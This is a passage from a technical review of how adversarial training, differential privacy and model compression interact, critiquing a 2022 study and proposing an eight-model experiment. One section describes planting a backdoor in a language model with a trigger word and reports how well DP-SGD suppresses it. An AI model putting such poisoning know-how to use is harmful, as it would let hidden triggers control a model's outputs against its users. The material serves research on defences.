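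The method worked on a toy problem with points in a plane. Training on 75 of the 898 points gave a robust accuracy of 95.4%, while training on all of them gave 91.7%. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the chosen images were so far apart that the balls overlapped and the guarantee no longer applied. The method still did better than condensation but worse than random selection, reaching 23.1% on CIFAR-10. For real images, a trainer who needs a smaller data set is probably better off with a random sample.

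### Why studies disagree

Some researchers report that pruning makes networks more robust, and others that it makes them less robust. One reason is that they use different baselines. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Ye and colleagues, a network pruned from width 16 to width 1 was 3.6 points more robust than a network of the same size trained from scratch, but 11.3 points less robust than the original network.

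The degree of compression matters just as much. In *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021) tested nine pruning methods on networks without adversarial training. They retrained a ResNet-18 after each round of pruning and attacked it under several distance measures. The table shows some results for one method, which removes the smallest individual weights across the whole network.

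| Test | Unpruned | Half the weights left | A sixteenth left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 85.6% | 86.2% | 86.0% |
| ℓ∞ attack, 0.25/255 | 68.5% | 69.5% | 62.7% |
| ℓ∞ attack, 1/255 | 34.8% | 37.7% | 15.8% |
| ℓ0 attack, 70 changed pixels | 47.7% | 48.4% | 25.1% |

Mild pruning seemed to help slightly, but Merkle and colleagues used only 256 test images for this network, so gains of a point or two are weak evidence, even averaged over five runs. The losses from heavy pruning are too large to be chance. Clean accuracy stayed the same throughout, so a developer who checked only that would have had no reason to suspect these losses.

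The results also depended on the type of attack. Under an ℓ2 attack, some networks with whole filters removed were more robust than the unpruned one, even after heavy compression. The reason is unknown. Someone who tested only with ℓ2 attacks might recommend removing filters, but this was the worst of three pruning schemes in Ye and colleagues' ℓ∞ tests.

Weak attacks have probably made the favourable results look better than they are. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, the two main studies reporting that pruning alone improves robustness did not use PGD. Both also retrained their networks after pruning, and studies that skip this step tend to find larger losses.

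## What happens when all three are combined, and why did so few studies try?

The only direct test of adversarial training, differential privacy and compression together still seems to be a 2022 study by Usynin and colleagues, a ten-page paper in a workshop volume from a medical imaging conference. It shows that one training pipeline can include all three, but its design makes it hard to tell what each contributes.

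Usynin and colleagues trained ResNet-9 and the larger ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on chest X-rays of children with and without pneumonia. Two clients, one of them hostile, trained each model together. The study included ordinary models and private models with ε set to 1.7, 3.4 or 7.0. They replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which is compatible with DP-SGD.

They made adversarial examples with PGD, FGSM and FAB, at a budget of 8/255. These examples made up 10% to 40% of the training data. Some runs used the examples for adversarial training, and others used them as the hostile client's poison. After training, they converted the weights and activations from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers, using public images to choose the rounding scale. They then ran white-box and transfer attacks on each model. Their software for these steps is called PSREval.

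### Gains and costs

Quantisation shrank ResNet-9 by 74.4% and ResNet-18 by 76.6%, about the reduction expected from going from 32 bits to 8, and changed clean accuracy by at most one percentage point. It raised robust accuracy against transfer attacks by up to 5 points in ResNet-9 and up to 20 in ResNet-18, but made no significant difference against an insider who had the trained model's weights.

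The 20-point gain probably came from a model without differential privacy, because Usynin and colleagues observed that quantisation affected robustness less in private models than in ordinary ones. If so, the study's most striking result does not show the effect of combining all three methods.

Adversarial training made the models more robust in every setting, but lowered the clean accuracy of ResNet-18 by up to 13 points. Private models lost much less clean accuracy. PGD was the best choice for private training, although it took up to eight times as long as FGSM when 40% of the data were adversarial. FAB made training 20 times slower and cut accuracy to 20%. Using 20% adversarial data usually gave the most robust model, though no single share was best in every setting.

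The results for differential privacy were the most mixed. When the hostile client poisoned the training data, private models were far more robust than ordinary ones, even with 40% of the data poisoned. Against transfer attacks, they were generally within two points of the ordinary models, but the results depended heavily on which model the attacker had used to make the examples. In some cases, examples made on one private model fooled another private model of the same architecture almost every time. When the examples were made on an ordinary model, the private target kept a robust accuracy of 30% and the ordinary target only 5%. A hospital that publishes a private model might therefore help someone attack similar private models elsewhere.

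### Problems with the design

Low accuracy makes many of these comparisons hard to interpret. If an attack takes an ordinary model from 90% accuracy to 55%, and a private model from 60% to 50%, the private model loses far fewer points but gets more attacked images wrong. Usynin and colleagues report some results as accuracy lost and others as accuracy kept, and the two measures can favour different models. They attribute the poor results of private models under transfer attacks mainly to low accuracy after training, but acknowledge that they could not separate this from other causes. Counting only the images that both models classify correctly before the attack would have helped.

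It is also unclear how closely their adversarial training resembles the standard kind. They describe generating an adversarial data set and then using it during training, which suggests that they made the examples beforehand. Standard PGD training makes new ones at every step.

The reported timings suggest that the examples were instead made afresh each epoch. If one gradient pass over the training data counts as one unit, an epoch with fresh examples for 40% of the data takes 1.4 units with FGSM and 5 with ten-step PGD, a ratio of about 3.6. If the examples were made once and reused for 20 epochs, the totals would be 20.4 and 24 units, a ratio of about 1.2. The reported eightfold difference exceeds both ratios but is much harder to explain if the examples were made only once. Either way, this study attacked at most 40% of the images, whereas standard PGD training attacks all of them. That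 probably reduces both the robustness gained and the membership leakage, since Song and colleagues found that leakage rose with the share of attacked images.

The study could have used stronger evasion tests. AutoAttack had been available for two years, but the study ran only one of its four attacks, FAB, alongside ten-step PGD and FGSM. *RobustMQ* (2023), a benchmark of quantised models, found that AutoAttack was stronger than PGD on such models, and PGD stronger than FGSM. Omitting the other three attacks matters more for private models, because PGD relies on gradients, which can be misleading in these models. Square, the AutoAttack attack that doesn't use gradients, would have provided a check on the PGD results.

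The gain from quantisation needs a harder test too. Rounding to 8 bits hardly changed the models' answers on clean images, so a 20-point rise under attack is surprising. *RobustMQ* also reports that quantised ResNet-18 models became more robust as the number of bits fell. But an attacker who expects quantisation can prepare the examples on a quantised copy, and the gain might then disappear. Quantisation had no effect on white-box attacks, which fits a study in the review by Pavlitska and colleagues, where quantising the weights made no difference once the attack exceeded a critical strength.

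Results on quantisation also vary with the order of operations. According to Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, earlier studies disagreed because only some trained for robustness, and those that did trained at different stages of quantisation. Usynin and colleagues quantised only after training, so their findings may not hold for networks trained with rounding in place.

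### The privacy claim

Usynin and colleagues write that private training with PGD lets a federation resist attacks on privacy as well as on accuracy. Their main experiments include no inference attack, so the privacy claim rests on the guarantee of DP-SGD. That is a reasonable basis at ε = 1.7, but at ε = 7.0 the guarantee rules out very little, and only an attack could show how much the model leaks in practice.

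Making the adversarial examples beforehand could also weaken the privacy guarantee. In ordinary private adversarial training, the attack uses the current weights, which the privacy accounting already covers. If the examples instead come from an earlier model trained on the same patients without differential privacy, each patient's altered X-ray depends slightly on everyone else's data, so removing one patient could change the whole training set. Using a privately trained or public model to make the examples would avoid this. If the altered X-rays are added to the originals instead of replacing them, a patient may also appear twice, which can double that patient's ε.

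Quantisation does not have this problem, because the calibration images were public. A hospital that calibrated the model on its own patients' X-rays would lose the privacy guarantee for those patients.

### Can private training resist poisoning?

Resistance to a client who poisons 40% of the training data would be a valuable side effect, but later evidence casts doubt on whether it holds generally. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) planted a backdoor in Llama-3.2-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model. They inserted the meaningless word "cf" into some of the 67,349 training texts and gave those texts a label they had chosen. The table shows how often the trigger word then produced that label.

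| Poisoned texts | No defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

DP-SGD almost eliminated the backdoor when 67 texts were poisoned, but had almost no effect when 3,367 were, or 5% of the data. This is because clipping and noise limit the influence of each record, but poisoned records all push the model in the same direction, so their effects add up. A batch of 1,000 contains about one poisoned text in the first case and about 50 in the second. Clipping limits each text's gradient to length C, so 50 of them together can reach 50C. At a noise level of σ = 1, the noise in any one direction is typically about C, which is enough to hide one text's gradient but not the combined effect of 50.

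The privacy guarantee therefore cannot explain resistance to 40% poisoned data. Usynin and colleagues suggest that DP-SGD reduces the influence of outliers, but 40% of a data set is too large a share to count as outliers. Their attack also differed, since it used adversarial examples to lower accuracy instead of planting a backdoor. The hostile client took its false labels from a model's predictions, so a model that could barely tell the classes apart may have produced a weaker poison. Waheed and colleagues also cite an analysis that attributes the benefit to clipping alone, at privacy budgets too loose to certify anything. In another study they cite, private models were easier to poison than ordinary ones.

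### What compression does to privacy

Compression can change privacy as well as robustness, but quantisation has little effect on privacy at the precision most people use. *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested eight membership inference attacks on models compressed by six quantisation methods. Models with 4 to 8 bits remained about as vulnerable as full-precision ones. At 2 bits the risk fell, but so did accuracy, and adding existing privacy defences gave little further protection. The 8-bit models of Usynin and colleagues therefore probably leaked about as much as the originals.

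Studies of pruning have reached different results. *Against Membership Inference Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a pruning algorithm that lowered the attack's accuracy by up to 13.6% while keeping the network's accuracy competitive. *GECKO* (2020) also found less leakage after heavy pruning, but test accuracy fell, and retraining the pruned network often made the attack more accurate than it had been against the unpruned one. Both studies predate LiRA and measured the attack's average accuracy, so neither shows what happens to the most exposed records.

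Studying the methods two at a time can miss a problem with retraining. A pruned robust network usually needs further adversarial training to recover its robustness, which is fine when privacy doesn't matter. Pruning a private network doesn't weaken its privacy guarantee, provided nobody retrains it on private data. When all three methods are combined, the retraining must also use DP-SGD, which takes up part of the privacy budget. By the simplest rule for adding up privacy losses, a hospital with a total ε of 1.7 might use 1.2 for the main training run and 0.5 for retraining, so both would be noisier. Retraining on public images would avoid this, if suitable images exist.

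A similar problem arises in the federated setting, where Usynin and colleagues present compression partly as a way to reduce communication but quantise the model only after the clients have finished exchanging weights. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, or 45 megabytes at 32 bits. A hospital that takes part in 100 rounds sends and receives about 9 gigabytes, while quantising the finished model reduces its size by 34 megabytes.

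Quantising the updates themselves would save more, and computing in low precision during training could too. But Gao, Tu and colleagues found in *DPQuant* that low-precision training reduced accuracy far more with DP-SGD than with ordinary training, because the privacy noise amplifies the rounding errors. Adversarial training would then have to start from a weaker model, and it is unknown how much this would reduce robustness.

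### Can anyone predict the interactions?

A reliable rule for predicting how defences interact would make some of these experiments unnecessary. The survey by Duddu and colleagues offers a rule for how a single defence affects a single risk. It lists factors linked to overfitting and memorisation, and notes whether each goes up or down with the defence and with the risk. Matching directions suggest that the defence raises the risk, and opposite directions suggest that it lowers it. When factors point to different conclusions, an expert decides which one dominates, and an experiment then tests the conclusion.

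For adversarial training and membership inference, the survey gives six shared factors:

| Factor | Goes with stronger defence | Goes with greater risk | Suggested effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the training set | larger | smaller | less leakage |
| Number of rare cases | fewer | more | less leakage |
| Reliance on stable features | more | less | less leakage |
| Distance from the class boundary | larger | smaller | less leakage |
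| Difference in behaviour on members and non-members | larger | larger | more leakage |
| Size of the model | larger | larger | more leakage |

A simple vote would give the wrong answer by four to two. The rule gives the right one because Duddu and colleagues treat the difference between members and non-members as dominant, arguing that most inference attacks exploit it. That is sensible, but the dominant factor is easier to choose when the answer is already known. The rule also depends on the assumption that overfitting and memorisation underlie all these interactions, which Torp and colleagues dispute for reconstruction.

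The survey found 14 pairs of a defence and a risk that nobody had studied, including adversarial training with attribute inference, and differential privacy with model theft. Duddu and colleagues tested their predictions for two other pairs, and both held. They treat compression only as a change in model size, not as a defence, and include pruning and lower precision among their suggested remedies. Their reasoning implies that smaller models should leak less, which matches the results for pruned networks in *GECKO* before retraining but not after.

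*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) proposes a second rule, Def\Con, for predicting whether two defences will conflict. If both act at the same stage, it predicts a conflict when the later one changes the whole model, because this can undo the work of the earlier one. If they act at different stages, it predicts a conflict only when the earlier one relies on a weakness that the later one removes. For example, an owner might plant a backdoor as a watermark, and adversarial training might then erase it. Def\Con reached a balanced accuracy of 90% on eight combinations from earlier work and 86% on 30 new ones, compared with 40% and 36% for a rule based only on whether the stages differ.

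Def\Con's predictions for the three methods here are debatable. It predicts a conflict between adversarial training and DP-SGD because both act during training and change the whole model. That is plausible if they are applied one after the other, but DP-Adv and similar methods merge them into a single training step, which Def\Con does not cover. It predicts no conflict when pruning follows adversarial training, because adversarial training does not rely on a weakness that pruning removes. Yet heavy pruning can lower a robust model's accuracy under attack by 20 points.

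Def\Con checks combinations of three or more defences in pairs, and Duddu, Zhang and Asokan argue that this loses nothing. The retraining problem is a counterexample. Each pair has a workable method, but the method for robust pruning retrains on the original data, and the method for private pruning can't do this without using more of the privacy budget. Def\Con also doesn't account for the model's accuracy, although many of the drawbacks of combining defences show up as lower accuracy.

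### Why so few studies tried

Robustness, privacy and compression have mostly been studied by different researchers, using different measures of success. A robustness paper typically reports accuracy under attack at 8/255, while a privacy paper reports ε or the share of training-set members an attack identifies. Compression papers usually report bits per weight or the share of weights removed. There is no agreed way to judge whether halving ε justifies losing five points of robust accuracy.

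The fields also favour different models. The most robust image classifiers are very large, whereas researchers who train private models from scratch have often used small networks without batch normalisation. Combining the methods is therefore not as simple as applying the best technique from one field to the best model from another.

Cresswell argues in his position paper that this separation is a general fault in research on trustworthy AI. Researchers usually choose one or two goals, show an improvement, and rarely check what happens to the rest. He reviews fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty measurement, and finds a harmful interaction between every pair. He recommends shared benchmarks that measure several goals at once. He also wants publication venues to allow longer papers and reward authors for documenting side effects, because the present system favours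 short papers with record scores. The usual format leaves little room for such work. The study by Usynin and colleagues, for example, runs to ten pages and covers two data sets, two networks, three privacy settings and three attacks.

Cresswell's examples support his call for wider testing more than his claim that harmful interactions are pervasive. He searched for harmful cases and deliberately left out helpful ones, so finding a harmful case for each pair shows only that such cases exist. He also writes that all six defences tested by Song and colleagues made membership inference easier, but the certified defences made it harder on Fashion-MNIST. Neither his five goals nor the broader studies he cites include compression.

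Training time is another obstacle. Jebreel and Sánchez took about 29 hours to train their shadow models for LiRA, and ten-step PGD would increase that to up to 319 hours. If clipping each record's gradient doubles the time a weight update takes, private models would take 58 hours, and models with both defences would take 348. These four kinds of training would take 754 hours in total, about a month on the same equipment, for one data set, one network and one privacy budget. Testing all three privacy budgets used by Usynin and colleagues would take more than two months.

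Software has not made the work much easier. Waheed and colleagues compared 11 libraries and found none that could measure how a defence against one risk affects other risks. Their own library, Amulet, covers eight risks, using PGD for evasion and LiRA for membership inference. But it cannot yet combine adversarial training with DP-SGD, because both act during training. Its list of defences also does not include quantisation.

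Amulet still provides some evidence on two of the 14 unstudied pairs. For outlier removal and model theft, removing outliers made the original model less accurate, but stolen copies agreed with it almost as closely as before. For adversarial training and attribute inference, the training changed the attack's accuracy on census records by only about two points. On a set of face photographs, the attack's accuracy at inferring race rose from 67% to 72% at one perturbation budget, but this was within the variation between runs, and its accuracy at inferring sex fell slightly. Waheed and colleagues rightly draw no firm conclusion about this pair.

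They also suggest that adversarial training may make models easier to steal, because stolen copies often agreed more closely with the original as the training budget grew. But their comparison includes no undefended model. In a separate experiment from the same paper, copies of undefended CIFAR-10 models agreed with the originals on 86.5% of inputs. Copies of adversarially trained models agreed on 79% to 87%, depending on the budget. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but together they give little reason to think adversarially trained models are easier to copy.

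### How far the gap has closed

In 2022, Usynin and colleagues wrote that researchers had not studied adversarial training combined with other robustness methods in enough detail. They added that work combining it with DP-SGD had ignored compression and attackers who interfere with training. The research gap is now much smaller for pairs of methods. Several studies have trained models that are both private and robust, Piras and colleagues have compared ten ways of pruning robust networks, and there is now a broad test of membership inference on quantised models.

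No study since 2022 seems to have trained models that are private, robust and compressed, then tested them against both attacks that cause mistakes and attacks that expose private data. Some newer results make the 2022 findings harder to rely on, especially those on poisoning.

### A minimal experiment

The smallest test that could separate the effects of adversarial training, DP-SGD and 8-bit quantisation has eight versions of one model, one for each on-off combination. Only four versions have to be trained, because quantising them afterwards produces the other four. All eight should use the same network with group normalisation, the same public pre-training and the same data. The adversarial versions should use new PGD examples at every step, and the private ones should clip one gradient per record.

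These invented figures for robust accuracy show why all eight are necessary:

| Training | Full precision | 8-bit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% | 4% | +2 |
| Private | 1% | 3% | +2 |
| Adversarial | 46% | 45% | −1 |
| Private and adversarial | 30% | 22% | −8 |

Write Q for the change that quantisation causes. If the three methods interacted only in pairs, Q for the last row would be

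Q(adversarial) + Q(private) − Q(ordinary) = −1 + 2 − 2 = −1,

and the final model would have a robust accuracy of 29%. The actual figure in this example is 22%. The missing seven points are a three-way interaction, which no study of pairs could have revealed.

Tuning needs as much care as the attacks. Bu and Zhang found that at the same ε, the settings that give the best clean accuracy differ from those that give the best robustness. Each version should therefore get the same number of tuning runs, on public data, with the selection rule fixed in advance. To control for the private model's low accuracy, it would help to also test an ordinary model that stops training when it reaches the same clean accuracy. If both models are equally easy to fool, the privacy noise is probably not the cause.

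Evasion tests should attack each version with AutoAttack, using a smooth substitute for the rounding steps, and with a second attack that uses only the predicted labels. They should use budgets of 1/255 and 2/255 as well as 8/255, because models without adversarial training will score close to zero at the largest budget, hiding any differences between them. Examples made on each version should also be tested on the other seven, to show whether attacks made on private models transfer unusually well.

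LiRA is the natural choice for testing membership inference, with shadow models trained and compressed in the same way as the target model. The evaluation should report the share of members the attack finds at a 0.1% false-positive rate, and the share of deliberately mislabelled training images it finds.

Testing model inversion requires a different data set, such as photographs with one person per class, because a reconstructed "pneumonia" image identifies nobody. Researchers should adapt the attack to each version of the model and have people judge the results, since automatic scorers give conflicting results for robust models. A federated version of the experiment would also test whether images can be reconstructed from the hospitals' updates.

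The test set has to be large. With 10,000 images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about half a percentage point from chance alone. The three-way interaction combines eight of these accuracies, so its standard error could be about 1.4 points, and an effect smaller than about three points might go unnoticed. With 600 X-rays, the interaction's standard error would be nearly six points. Testing every version on the same images reduces the error, but differences between training runs add to it, so each version needs several runs.
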